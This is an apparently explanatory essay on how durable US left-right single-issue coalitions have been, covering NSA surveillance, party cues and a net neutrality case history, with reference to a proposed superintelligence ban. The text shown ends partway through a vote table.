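# How long left-right coalitions against technologies and corporate power last, and what this means for a superintelligence ban

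## What a left-right single-issue coalition is and how to tell whether it lasted

A left-right single-issue coalition is an alliance of people from the left and right wings of politics who agree on one demand and set aside their other disagreements. In the United States, these alliances usually form against something, such as a weapon, a spying program or a bank rescue, and often face opposition from the leaders and centrists of both parties. One of the newest wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all kinds of thinking. Its supporters include progressives and populist conservatives who agree on little else. Eight earlier coalitions, from the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s to the TikTok law of 2024, offer some evidence of how long such an alliance is likely to last.

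A vote in the House of Representatives on July 24, 2013 shows what a left-right single-issue coalition looks like. Justin Amash, a conservative Republican from Michigan, proposed to cut off money for the National Security Agency's mass collection of Americans' phone records, a program that Edward Snowden had just exposed. The American Civil Liberties Union urged liberals to support the proposal, and FreedomWorks, a group on the right, urged conservatives to do the same, according to LegBranch's *How Can We Explain the Amash Vote to Defund the NSA?* (2013). The proposal lost by 217 votes to 205. Voting for it were 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats, while 134 Republicans and 83 Democrats voted against it, including the leaders of both parties, according to The Week's *The failed Amash amendment and the shifting politics of national security*. Many of the same people had helped to defeat two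 online piracy bills in 2011 and 2012. Fortune's *Close NSA vote shows increasing tension between privacy and security* (2013) called the alliance one of convenience, limited to privacy and online freedom. That description is close to a definition of a single-issue coalition.

### Centrist deals and silent majorities

In a left-right coalition, both wings want the whole of the same demand, so neither moves toward the middle on it. Newspapers call this bipartisan, along with deals between Republican and Democratic centrists. In a centrist deal, each side gives up part of what it wanted, the result lies between the two parties, and the wings complain. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the best-known champion of left-right coalitions, insists on the difference. A new lobbying effort for nuclear power, for example, was fronted by two former Democratic officeholders and two former Republican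 ones, but it was not a left-right coalition. When an interviewer pointed out who was fronting it, Nader answered that corporate liberals had been converging with corporate conservatives for years (Democracy Now!, *Ralph Nader on TPP, GM Recall, Nuclear Power*).

Agreement among voters can also look like a coalition, but a coalition exists only once identifiable people on both sides have committed to the same demand and are working for it. A poll may find that most Republicans and most Democrats dislike the same thing, but the respondents have not agreed on the wording of a demand, do not know one another and lose nothing by changing their minds. Nader concedes in WBUR's *Ralph Nader On Why Libertarians And Liberals Should Unite* (2014) that the alliance so far shows up mainly in polls, and the stated aim is to put an "operational cutting edge" on it.

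### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), explains how people with opposed beliefs can commit to the same result through what he calls an incompletely theorized agreement. They accept the result, and perhaps a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on the underlying principle. For example, three people can support the same endangered species law when one thinks people have obligations to nature itself, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure plant will yield a medicine. The method also works for small groups of experts. The seven members of the US Sentencing Commission could not rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, and had too little evidence to set sentences by how well they deter, so they based their guidelines mainly on average past sentences.

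Sunstein also describes the reverse case, in which people agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Legislators do this when they tell an agency to make its rules "feasible" or "reasonable" and let the agency decide what that means. A coalition to "rein in the banks" has this kind of agreement, and its supporters discover what they disagree about when somebody drafts the bill. "Stop collecting everyone's phone records" is instead an agreement on a particular. Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) recommends moving toward the particular whenever an abstraction causes a quarrel.

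Everyone who joins such a coalition gives up little. A conservative who votes with progressives on surveillance, for example, concedes nothing on taxes or abortion. Sunstein writes that even the losers of such a decision "lose a decision, but not the world," meaning that they keep their convictions.

This kind of agreement can also be fragile, because its supporters never settled what their demand was for. Suppose a developer offers to freeze the rare plant's seeds and then build on its habitat. The supporter who wanted the medicine may well accept, while the one who believes in obligations to nature will not. A milder measure offered in place of a coalition's demand, a substitute for short, can thus split people who sincerely agreed. Sunstein developed the idea chiefly for judges, who have professional reasons to keep their grand theories out of a ruling, and notes that democratic politics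 has no such taboo. Campaigners need money and crowds, and deep convictions attract both, so each wing keeps proclaiming reasons that the other rejects.

### Nader's case for the alliance

Nader turned the observation into a strategy in *Unstoppable* (2014), whose subtitle describes an alliance "to Dismantle the Corporate State." He calls the process convergence and defines it, as quoted in Raymond Fischer's review, as "voluntary alliances for the common good" between people of the right and the left. He claims that large numbers on both sides already oppose the same things, among them corporate subsidies, trade agreements, mass surveillance and lenient treatment of Wall Street. Nader argues that corporations and their allies in both parties keep power by dividing the two sides over social issues, and that left and right would be a majority if they set those fights aside and acted on what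 they share. He lists 25 reforms they could begin with.

Nader's clearest example is trade, which fits the definition of an incompletely theorized agreement, although he doesn't use the term. The left opposed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a planned trade agreement among Pacific Rim countries, out of concern for workers, the environment and the price of medicines, and the right opposed it out of concern for national sovereignty.

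Nader also cites precedents. In 1983 Congress stopped paying for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor, a nuclear project in Tennessee that President Reagan and big business supported. IVN's *Ralph Nader Finds Common Ground to Unite Conservatives, Liberals* names the National Taxpayers Union among the conservative groups that helped. In 1986 a Republican senator and a Democratic congressman led Congress in strengthening the False Claims Act, which protects people who report fraud against the government. Another of Nader's examples is the McCain-Feingold campaign finance law of 2002, which he says the Supreme Court later "eviscerated."

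These precedents show that left-right coalitions sometimes win, but they give little support for calling them "unstoppable." Nader said in 2014 that opponents in the House already had the votes to block fast track, the procedure by which Congress votes on a trade agreement without amending it. Congress approved fast track the next year. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Pacific agreement in 2017, so its opponents owed that outcome to one party's leader, after failing to get it from Congress.

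A deeper difficulty is that people who oppose the same corporate power can want opposite things from government. In *Ralph Nader Q&A*, a friendly interview in the libertarian magazine Reason, Nader and his interviewer both condemn what the right calls crony capitalism. The interviewer then asks whether a company could grow to 60 or 70 percent of a market without any help from the state, or whether a company of that size must always need regulating. Someone who thinks government props up big firms wants government to do less, while someone who thinks big firms escape government wants it to do more.

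### What a bill has to get through

Nader's majority would also have to get its bills through Congress, where a majority is often not enough. The House of Representatives, with 435 members, and the Senate, with 100, must both pass the same text. A new bill normally goes first to a committee, where most bills die. The committee's chair belongs to the majority party and can decline to take the bill up.

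A bill that leaves committee still needs a floor vote, a vote of the whole chamber, and the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills get one. Political scientists call this agenda control. In the House, the leaders work through the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate. The Amash proposal was an amendment to a defense spending bill. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 2397—Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2014* (2013) records that the committee approved the terms for that bill by 8 votes to 4 and the House adopted them the next day. Those terms allowed 100 amendments, according to Legislative Bulletin's *Amendments to H.R. 2397 (Part II)* (2013). If the committee had left out Amash's, no vote would have recorded its 205 supporters. LegBranch notes the conventional view that leaders schedule only what they have the votes to pass. Speaker John Boehner opposed the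 amendment but allowed the vote under a policy of letting the House "work its will," and coalitions cannot count on leaders to do that.

In the Senate, a minority can prolong debate on most bills indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end it, a threshold set in 1975. The president can veto a bill that passes both chambers, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each. These rules make blocking a bill easier than passing one. A blocking coalition, which is too small to pass its own bill but large enough to stop someone else's, needs only 41 senators. States pass laws too, but a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption.

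### How the pattern looks in voting records

Political scientists place legislators on a left-right scale based on how they vote, not how they describe themselves. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the standard method in the 1980s. Voteview's *About the project* compares the result to a road map, on which legislators with more similar voting records are closer together. Through most of American history, the map's main axis has run from liberal to conservative.

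The method assumes that a typical vote splits the line at one point, with yes votes on one side and no votes on the other. Seven imaginary legislators, numbered from left to right, show what happens when the two ends vote together.

| Legislator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Ends against the middle | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
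| Distance from the center | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A single cut between legislators 4 and 5 explains the ordinary vote without error, but no single cut does this for the other vote. A cut after legislator 2, with yes on the left, gets legislators 6 and 7 wrong. A cut before legislator 6, with yes on the right, gets legislators 1 and 2 wrong. The two cuts fit equally well, but the first implies that the proposal was left-wing and the second that it was right-wing.

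The statistical version fails in the same way. A standard model puts the chance of a yes vote at Λ(a + bx), where x is the legislator's position, a and b are numbers fitted to the vote, and Λ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. For the ends-against-the-middle vote, the best-fitting value of b is exactly zero, so the model ignores ideology and gives all seven legislators the same chance of voting yes, 4 in 7. Yet the bottom row of the table shows that the legislators who voted yes were exactly those at distance 2 or more from the center.

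LegBranch applied this idea to the Amash vote by including each member's distance from the center in its analysis. Members farther from the center, on both the left and the right, were more likely to vote yes, even after allowing for party, length of service and earlier votes on the Patriot Act, the law behind the program. Liberals were also more supportive of the amendment than conservatives, while party membership by itself made no detectable difference. The analysis leaves out first-term members.

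Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, model votes that set both ends of the political scale against the middle. For each vote, the model estimates the point on the scale where support peaks and allows support to fall on both sides, so a legislator can reject a bill "from below" or "from above." When the estimated peak is far out at one end, support runs in one direction, as in an ordinary vote, so the model covers both kinds. They estimate that nearly 17 percent of House roll calls in 2019 and 2020 did not fit the one-directional pattern. Across the seven Congresses from 2007 on, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

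In most of the paper's examples, the two ends voted alike because they wanted opposite things, so those figures shouldn't be read as a count of left-right coalitions. On a 2019 bill to avert a government shutdown, Republicans voted no because it contained no money for a border wall, and some liberal Democrats voted no because it did too little to cut border detention. Such votes also distort the scores of individual legislators. The Squad, a small group of left-wing House Democrats that includes Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, sometimes voted with Republicans against their own party's bills, and a standard model placed its six members between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House of 2021 and 2022. *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress* (Fowler and Lewis, 2026) allowed for protest votes, in which members of the majority party oppose a bill they prefer to no bill, and the six then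 ranked among the seven most liberal. It found only two votes since the late 1880s in which such protests changed the outcome.

A roll call can show that the left and right ends voted together, but finding out whether they wanted the same thing requires reading the text and the speeches. In the Amash vote, both ends wanted to defund the same program, while in the shutdown vote they would have replaced the bill with contradictory ones. Looking for the ends voting together can also miss real coalitions, because a coalition that also wins over the center produces a lopsided vote in which the ends no longer stand out.

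### Four tests and eight cases

Durability here means how far a coalition keeps its members on both sides, and its gains, after power changes hands. The calendar alone is a poor measure. Opposing a program is easy while the other party's president runs it, and the strain comes when one's own party takes over. Four tests make the idea usable:

1. Members: politicians or organizations from both sides still publicly back the same demand.
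2. Voters: most supporters of each party still agree with it when pollsters ask.
3. Enactment: the demand has become a binding rule. A resolution that merely expresses an opinion does not count, and neither does a company's promise.
4. Survival: the rule is still in force, and officials still apply it, after a change of power. A rule can fail this test without any repeal. It may reach its sunset, the date on which it expires unless Congress renews it, or a weaker federal law may preempt it, or the officials in charge may stop enforcing it.

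A coalition can pass some of these tests and fail others. Politicians may abandon a cause their voters still favor, for instance when the other party takes it over. McCain-Feingold passed the enactment test, but the Supreme Court, rather than a new majority in Congress, later undid much of it. The campaign against the Clinch River reactor had no rule to defend after it won; it only needed the project to stay cancelled. For coalitions that try to block something, the enactment test is therefore whether they stopped it, and the survival test is whether it was later revived.

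The years below are those of the main campaign; "on" marks campaigns or disputes with no clear end date.

| Case | Years | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | 1980–1984 | The United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons |
| Net neutrality | 2006 on | Internet providers treat all lawful traffic alike |
| Bank bailouts | 2008 on | No public money to rescue big banks |
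| GMO labeling | 2012–2016 | Labels on food made from genetically modified crops |
| Right to repair | 2012 on | Manufacturers supply the parts, tools and manuals that repairs require |
| Surveillance reform | 2013 on | No mass collection of Americans' records, and no searches of their messages without a warrant |
| Big Tech antitrust | 2021–2022 | The largest platforms may not favor their own products |
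| TikTok | 2024 on | The app's Chinese owner sells it, or US app stores drop it |

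## How an issue becomes partisan

Left-right coalitions form on issues where a person's party is a poor predictor of their opinion. Many of those issues later become partisan, and a bill is then hard to pass even if the party that adopts it holds a majority. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee identified 254 policy priorities of congressional majority parties over 30 years. The majority party clearly succeeded on only 10 of them, or 4 percent, without support from the minority party's members and top leaders, according to the University of Maryland's *Majority Party Rules*.

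### Polarization and partisan capture

An issue polarizes when the two parties move apart on it, meaning that the gap between the percentage of Democrats and the percentage of Republicans who support a demand widens over time. This gap has to be measured separately for politicians and for voters, because one group can divide while the other doesn't.

Partisan capture occurs when one party or its leader takes over a cause and the other party's members abandon it or stop speaking up for it. Members who still agree privately count as lost, because a coalition needs them to sponsor bills, speak and vote.

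Military aid to Ukraine became more partisan without Democrats taking over the cause. In May 2022, House Republicans voted 149 to 57 for a $40 billion aid bill. In April 2024, they voted 112 to 101 against a further $61 billion. Every Democrat who voted supported both bills, so the gap between the parties grew from 28 to 53 percentage points. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, still brought the second bill to the floor, and Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, campaigned for it.

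Background checks on gun buyers, by contrast, became one party's cause even though voters in both parties broadly agreed on them. Ronald Reagan had endorsed the bill that first required the checks nationwide. In April 2013 the Senate voted on a proposal by Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, to extend them to sales online and at gun shows. Polls found large majorities of both parties' voters in favor. But by then President Obama had made tighter gun laws one of his main causes, and only four Republican senators voted yes. The proposal failed, with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Toomey said afterward that some Republicans had not wanted to be seen helping the president. Politicians also split along party lines over net neutrality, while most voters in both parties agreed on it.

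A cause that one party has captured can regain bipartisan support as long as voters in both parties still agree on it, because a politician who returns to it risks little with their own voters. Once voters have also split along party lines, a politician who returns to it may lose a primary.

### Presidents divide Congress

Toomey's explanation fits a general theory. Frances Lee's *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) argues that because the president is the most visible leader of a party, members of that party tend to benefit when a presidential initiative passes. Members of the other party get little credit and may do worse at the next election, so even those who like the bill have a reason to vote no.

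Presidents could also prefer subjects on which the parties already disagree, such as taxes, so comparing their bills with other bills would not be enough to show that presidents cause the division. Lee's analysis of Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 therefore controls for issue content and examines ideologically divisive issues separately. The parties were still farther apart on items from the president's agenda.

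Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010) gives Lee's figures for issues on which the two sides had no clear positions. In the Senate, 39 percent of those issues ended in party-line votes, but the figure rose to 56 percent if the president had taken a position. The other 44 percent avoided a party-line vote even with the president involved.

Mother Jones also raises the possibility that the causation might run the other way. Presidential initiatives took up about 15 percent of Senate votes in the early 1980s and about 25 percent by 2010, and polarization may have pushed presidents to set more of the agenda. That could explain the rise over time, but it less easily explains the difference between 39 and 56 percent, which compares similar issues. Selection is harder to rule out, because even among issues with no obvious ideological content, a president may pick the ones the other party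 would have resisted anyway.

A president's endorsement can therefore help a left-right coalition by persuading the leaders of the president's party to schedule a vote, but it also gives the other party's members a reason to leave the coalition.

### Voters follow leaders

A party cue is a signal from a party or its leader that shows supporters which side of an issue their party is on. Its influence is hard to detect in ordinary polls because a conservative Republican who agrees with a conservative Republican president may be following the president or may already hold the same view.

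Donald Trump had taken both sides of several issues, which gave researchers a way to separate party loyalty from ideology. In late 2015, for example, he said that American wages were too high, and the following summer he said that the federal minimum wage should rise to $10 an hour. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) used real statements like these to tell some people that Trump held the liberal position on an issue and others that he held the conservative one, and then asked for their own views. A Republican who answers from conservative principle should reject the liberal position whoever holds it, while a party loyalist should move toward whichever position Trump is said to hold.

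Many Republicans behaved like loyalists. Those most likely to accept the cue, in either direction, were people who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump and self-described conservatives. The last group is surprising because conservatives have the most reason to refuse a liberal policy. Barber and Pope conclude that group loyalty motivates opinion more strongly than ideological principle, and that many people's claims to be conservative are "suspect."

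The experiment gives little reason to expect that voters who merely describe themselves as conservative are less likely than others to follow party leaders, though campaigners often assume this of the ideological wings. It may be true of the wings in Congress, where Amash and his allies defied the leaders of both parties.

The study is a limited guide to real campaigns. Respondents answered right after reading the cue, their answers had no consequences for them, and some may have been expressing support for Trump more than a view on the policy. The study also concerns one leader with an unusually devoted following, and even Trump could not always persuade his followers. When he recommended the COVID-19 vaccines at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed. By then many of his supporters had spent months hearing and repeating arguments against the vaccines.

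*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which compares survey answers from local policymakers in 2022 and 2023, shows what opinion on AI can look like before the parties have settled positions. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of government regulation and of policies on AI's effects on jobs, safety and fairness, but the two groups had more similar views about what AI would do. The gap on regulation also showed signs of narrowing, and by 2023 most of the Republicans surveyed supported regulation too.

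The survey gave respondents no cues, so it can't show what caused the gap. A general Republican dislike of regulation would be enough to produce it, even without cues from party leaders about AI. If that is the cause, a coalition that asks for government action starts at a disadvantage on the right, even among people who share its fears.

### Activists go home when their party wins

Besides people who agree with it, a campaign needs activists who will march, make phone calls and give money. The movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan lost many of its activists when Democrats gained power, although the wars continued.

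The sociologist Fabio Rojas and the political scientist Michael Heaney collected 5,398 completed surveys from demonstrators at 27 protests from January 2007 to December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. They also interviewed movement leaders and observed the protests. In *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), they argue that many Democrats had joined out of opposition to Republicans and withdrew once their own party was winning elections.

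At the high point, Democrats were up to 54 percent of the antiwar demonstrators, according to Reason's *Peace Nixed*. Truthdig's *Democrats Abandon the Anti-War Movement* reports that their share fell from 37 percent in January 2009 to 19 percent that November, during Obama's first year in office. If attendance by everyone else held steady, the number of Democrats fell even more steeply than their share. For example, if 100 people attended in January and all 63 non-Democrats still came in November, a 19 percent share would mean that only about 15 of the 37 Democrats remained, a loss of three in five.

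On that assumption, total attendance would have fallen by only about a fifth. Yet *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011) quotes Heaney as saying that attendance "declined precipitously" and reports him saying that the movement's money dried up. Other people probably left too, perhaps because a smaller protest no longer seemed worth the trip. Heaney and Rojas found that the departures also broke up the movement's broad alliances and encouraged smaller, more radical ones.

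There are other possible explanations. The surveys reached different people at each protest, so the share of Democrats depended partly on who had called the march. Some Democrats may also have stayed home because they trusted Obama to end the Iraq war, since he had spoken against the invasion in 2002. Trust is a less convincing reason for Afghanistan, where Obama escalated the war. The decline had also begun before Obama won. Good Authority's *What happened to the antiwar movement?*, summarizing a later book by the same two researchers, dates the first serious blow to 2006, when Democrats took control of Congress.

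The antiwar movement leaned heavily to the left, so it could lose most of its members after one election. A left-right coalition also has members in the losing party, and a defeat may make them more active. But the people still protesting will then be mostly the new president's opponents, which is itself a cue for the president's supporters to stay away.

### Parties follow their allied groups

Politicians also change sides when a group they depend on does. In *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009), the political scientist David Karol describes a party as a coalition of groups, such as unions, religious conservatives and gun owners, that care intensely about particular policies. Politicians keep the coalition together by giving each group what it wants on the policies it cares about, and they change their positions when a group changes its mind or a new one joins.

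Trade is Karol's example of an old ally changing its position. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, supported President Kennedy's trade expansion law in 1962. By the early 1970s, imports were threatening its members' jobs, and it was lobbying for quotas. Democrats in Congress moved toward protection as well. When the House approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, most Democrats sided with the unions over President Bill Clinton, a Democrat who had campaigned for the agreement. Democrats voted 156 to 102 against it, while Republicans voted 132 to 43 in favor.

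The parties' positions on abortion changed as new groups joined their coalitions. Religious conservatives became a mainstay of the Republican Party and feminists of the Democratic Party, and ambitious politicians adapted. Al Gore and Richard Gephardt both opposed abortion early in their House careers but later sought the presidency as supporters of abortion rights. Such conversions are an important part of Karol's evidence. When sitting members change their positions, a party can shift much faster than the decades it would take for voters to replace them.

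Party leaders are freer to take whatever position they think will attract voters when no organized group cares much about the subject, and Karol finds that those positions are less stable. A coalition on a new technology may begin in this situation. It can recruit from both parties because no important ally of either has objected yet, so its members' commitment is also untested.

Karol relies on case histories, which leave some doubt about how much the groups cause parties to change position. Union members are also voters, so a Democrat who turned against free trade may have been responding to the district as much as to the union. And because the book is about positions that changed, it doesn't show how often parties refuse what an ally asks for.

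### How conservatives came to support prison reform

In the 1980s and 1990s, Republicans won elections by promising longer prison sentences, and many Democrats copied them. Twenty years later, prominent conservatives were campaigning to send fewer people to prison. *Prison Break* (2016), by David Dagan and Steven Teles, explains this change and is the best evidence that an issue can also become less partisan.

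Conditions had become more favorable to prison reform. Crime had been falling since the early 1990s, so promising to be tough on it won fewer votes, and prisons were taking a growing share of state budgets. Conservatives also had to see reform as respectable, and Dagan and Teles give much of the credit for that to people whose conservatism was not in doubt. Charles Colson, an aide to President Nixon who went to prison over Watergate-era crimes, had founded a Christian ministry to prisoners. Pat Nolan, once the Republican leader in the California Assembly, joined Colson's organization after serving a prison sentence himself. They could tell other conservatives that redemption was a Christian idea and that prisons were a costly government program with poor results.

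The practical example came from Texas, where forecasters in 2007 expected the state to need about 17,000 more prison beds within five years. Jerry Madden, a Republican, and John Whitmire, a Democrat, persuaded the legislature to put $241 million into treatment and alternatives to prison instead. A conservative Texas think tank then promoted the results nationally through a campaign called Right on Crime, whose signatories included Newt Gingrich.

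The alliance held together because neither side asked the other to adopt its reasons. Liberals talked about racial injustice, while conservatives talked about wasted money and second chances. Liberal foundations paid for much of the research, and conservatives made the case to other conservatives. A Republican legislator could therefore vote for reform without appearing to give in to Democrats.

The reform's later history in Washington partly supports Lee's theory and partly contradicts it. A sentencing bill with Obama's support cleared a Senate committee in 2015, but McConnell, by then majority leader, never scheduled a floor vote. In 2018 Trump endorsed a narrower bill, the First Step Act, and the Senate passed it 87 to 12, with only Republicans opposed. Trump's endorsement won over hesitant Republicans, as Lee's theory would predict. Contrary to the theory, Democrats still supported the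 bill, even though its passage gave an opposing president a victory. They had wanted such a law for years, had helped write this one, and would have had to explain a no vote to civil rights groups allied with their party.

Conservative support for criminal justice reform has been less secure since violent crime rose in 2020. Ron DeSantis voted for an early version of the First Step Act as a congressman. Running for president in 2023, he called the law a "jailbreak bill" and promised to seek its repeal.

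### When each mechanism should be weak

Presidents are likely to divide Congress least on bills that few people notice. The newsletter Slow Boring argues that members of both parties pass a good deal of legislation together when the public isn't watching, because an obscure law doesn't count as a win for the president. It calls this "Secret Congress", and its examples include a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics and a 2020 law against money laundering. It advises campaigners to educate congressional staff and avoid noisy public pressure.

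Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* questions whether obscurity is the cause. A proposed ban on stock trading by members of Congress drew support from both parties despite wide publicity, and the 2021 infrastructure law passed the Senate with votes from both. Perhaps popular bills do well with or without publicity. But the infrastructure law is weak evidence about left-right coalitions, because centrists negotiated it and six left-wing Democrats voted against it in the House. The stock trading ban is a better comparison, though attracting sponsors is much easier than passing a law. In any case, a mass campaign can't stay obscure for long, since it needs publicity to recruit.

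Party cues should matter less to people who know the subject well or settled their opinion before a leader spoke. They should also have little effect when the leaders of both parties take the same side. A voter who hears that Obama and Boehner both opposed the Amash amendment can't tell from that which position is Democratic and which is Republican. Opposition from both leaderships makes a bill harder to pass, but it may keep either party from capturing the coalition behind it until one of the leaders changes sides.

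Activists are more likely to stay in a movement if they joined because they support its demand, rather than because they dislike the party in power. Organizers can't be sure how many of each they have until the activists' own party takes office. Groups that have raised money and recruited members under presidents of both parties have already shown that they don't depend on dislike of one party.

A party probably faces little pressure from allied groups when no major group has much at stake, or when its allies disagree with one another. Both conditions can change. A new technology that no union or business lobby cares about today may, within a few years, employ union members and enrich the companies that the lobby represents.

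## How net neutrality became a party-line issue

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers such as Comcast and Verizon should treat all lawful traffic alike, without blocking websites, slowing them down or charging their owners for faster delivery. In 2006 the liberal group MoveOn and the Christian Coalition campaigned for it together. In 2011 Congress voted on it almost strictly by party, and later votes went the same way. Most Republican voters still wanted the rules in 2017 polls.

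### Two legal categories

Much of the fight has been about how the government may enforce the principle. That depends on how the Communications Act, a 1934 law that Congress rewrote in 1996, classifies broadband. A "telecommunications service" comes under Title II of the act, which makes its provider a common carrier, like a telephone company. A common carrier must serve everyone on reasonable terms, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can regulate its prices. An "information service" comes under Title I and is exempt from nearly all of these rules.

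Congress never said plainly whether broadband is an information service or a telecommunications service. In 2002 the FCC decided that cable broadband was an information service. The Supreme Court upheld that choice in 2005, reasoning that the statute was ambiguous and that courts should defer to the agency's reading. A later commission was therefore free to classify broadband as a telecommunications service. The FCC has five members, at most three of them from one party, and the president picks the chair, so the rules could change whenever the presidency changed parties.

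Before 2006, net neutrality had some support from Republican officials. Michael Powell, the Republican chairman of the FCC, set out four "internet freedoms" in 2004. In 2005 the agency adopted a similar, nonbinding list and made a small telephone company in North Carolina stop blocking a rival's internet calls. That fall, the head of the company that would soon become the new AT&T complained to BusinessWeek about Google and other internet firms: "Why should they be allowed to use my pipes?" Supporters of net neutrality took this as a warning of what providers intended.

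### The coalition of 2006

In spring 2006 the House was preparing to vote on a major telecommunications bill with no meaningful protection for net neutrality. Free Press, a group that campaigns on media policy, responded by starting the SavetheInternet.com Coalition. Free Press' *Strange Bedfellows Unite to Save the Internet* (2006) lists MoveOn, Consumers Union, Gun Owners of America and the right-of-center blogger Glenn Reynolds among the charter members. Craig Fields of Gun Owners of America feared that telephone companies would favor some political views over others. He said in E-Commerce Times' *Coalition Calls on Congress to Save Internet* that what Congress is about to do is usually "basically un-American" when the far left and far right unite against it.

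The Christian Coalition had lobbied quietly for net neutrality but made no public statement. According to HuffPost's *How the Christian Coalition and MoveOn Saved Internet*, MoveOn's co-founder Joan Blades proposed working together to Michele Combs of the Christian Coalition, who quickly got approval. The two women had different reasons for supporting net neutrality. In Free Press' *One Million Americans Urge Senate to Save the Internet*, Blades calls the internet a public square, while Combs wants it to remain a free marketplace. They delivered a million petitions to Congress with Olympia Snowe, a Republican senator from Maine.

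Other conservatives objected from the start. On May 1, a week after the launch, FreedomWorks (2006) organized a letter to the House that called net neutrality the beginning of government regulation of the internet and linked it to MoveOn's "extreme ideology." FreedomWorks later supported the Amash amendment, but that amendment limited a government agency, while net neutrality required an agency to police private companies.

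The votes that year went badly for the coalition:

- In May, the House Judiciary Committee approved a neutrality bill by 20 votes to 13. Its sponsors were the committee's Republican chairman, James Sensenbrenner, and its senior Democrat, John Conyers. House leaders never brought it to the floor.
- In June, the House rejected an amendment by Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, to add neutrality rules to the telecommunications bill. The vote was 269 to 152, with only 11 Republicans in favor and 58 Democrats against.
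- Later that month, a similar amendment failed in the Senate Commerce Committee on an 11-11 tie. Snowe was the only Republican to vote for it.

The House passed the larger bill by 321 to 101, but it died in the Senate, where its sponsor couldn't find the 60 votes to end debate. Supporters of net neutrality had acted as a blocking coalition and helped to stop it.

### Democrats take up the cause, and two allies leave

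By February 2007 every major Democratic candidate for president had endorsed net neutrality, according to AlterNet's *Oppose Net Neutrality at Your Peril* (2007). Barack Obama made it a campaign promise. Support on the right was shrinking. Christianity Today's *Net Neutrality Divides Christian Conservative Groups* reports that 12 conservative and Christian conservative groups began lobbying against it in March 2008, while the Christian Coalition stayed in favor. Powell's Republican successor, Kevin Martin, still voted with the FCC's two Democrats that August to order Comcast to stop interfering with its customers' file sharing. The other two Republicans dissented, and an appeals court overturned the order in April 2010.

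By then Obama was president and a Democratic majority at the FCC was planning new rules. In August 2010 Google, which had sent its engineer Vint Cerf to speak at the coalition's launch, published a joint proposal with Verizon. It would have let the FCC punish discrimination on wired connections, but mobile providers would only have had to disclose their practices, and separate services that providers sold alongside ordinary internet access would have been exempt. Google argued that some enforceable protection was better than none. Its former allies accused it of selling out and pointed out that Verizon was now a major seller of phones running Google's Android software.

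Gun Owners of America left the coalition the same month. It said it had joined because it feared companies would block pro-gun views, but that the issue had since become government control of the internet.

In December 2010 the FCC's three Democrats adopted the rules over the votes of its two Republicans. Like the Google-Verizon proposal, the rules were stricter for wired connections than mobile ones, but they did forbid mobile providers from blocking websites. Verizon sued anyway, and in January 2014 it won most of its case. The court held that the FCC could not impose a common carrier's duties on companies while it classified their service as an information service. The commission could now either move broadband to Title II or write rules loose enough to let providers sell faster delivery.

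### Obama's statement and the changes of rule that followed

Tom Wheeler, the FCC's Democratic chairman, first proposed the looser rules, and several million public comments followed, most of them hostile. On November 10, 2014, six days after Republicans won control of the Senate, Obama publicly asked the FCC to adopt the strongest possible rules under Title II. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, replied that net neutrality was "Obamacare for the Internet." Republicans also accused Obama of improperly pressuring an independent agency. A Senate committee investigated the charge for two years and produced a report that the Techdirt writer Bode calls "bogus" in *net neutrality*.

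In January 2015, Republican leaders made a counteroffer, a draft bill by Senator John Thune and Representative Fred Upton that would have banned blocking, slowing and paid fast lanes on wired and mobile connections. It would also have barred the FCC from using Title II and limited its power to write further rules. Democrats had little reason to accept, since the FCC was about to give them more. The next month the commission voted 3 to 2 to move broadband to Title II, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2016.

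Under President Trump, the FCC's Republican majority repealed the rules in December 2017, again by 3 to 2. The following May, the Senate voted 52 to 47 to cancel the repeal. Susan Collins, John Kennedy and Lisa Murkowski were the only Republicans in favor. House Republican leaders did not schedule a vote. Supporters could have forced one with 218 members' signatures, but only one Republican, Mike Coffman of Colorado, signed. In April 2019, the Democratic-controlled House passed a bill to restore the rules, with one Republican vote, but Mitch McConnell kept it off the Senate floor.

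Several large companies, including Google, campaigned against the repeal in 2017. Netflix had been one of the loudest supporters of strong rules in 2014, but its chief executive, Reed Hastings, said in 2017 that it was now big enough to get the deals it wanted.

### Whether Obama's statement caused the split

The votes may have followed party lines because Obama's statement turned net neutrality into a Democratic cause, as the research on presidents and party cues would suggest. Alternatively, the parties may already have been divided over whether government should regulate the internet. We can compare these explanations by looking at the gap between the parties in successive votes.

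| Vote | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, June 2006: add neutrality rules | 140 of 198 | 11 of 222 | 66 |
| House, April 2011: keep the 2010 rules | 177 of 183 | 2 of 236 | 96 |
| Senate, May 2018: cancel the repeal | 49 of 49* | 3 of 50 | 94 |
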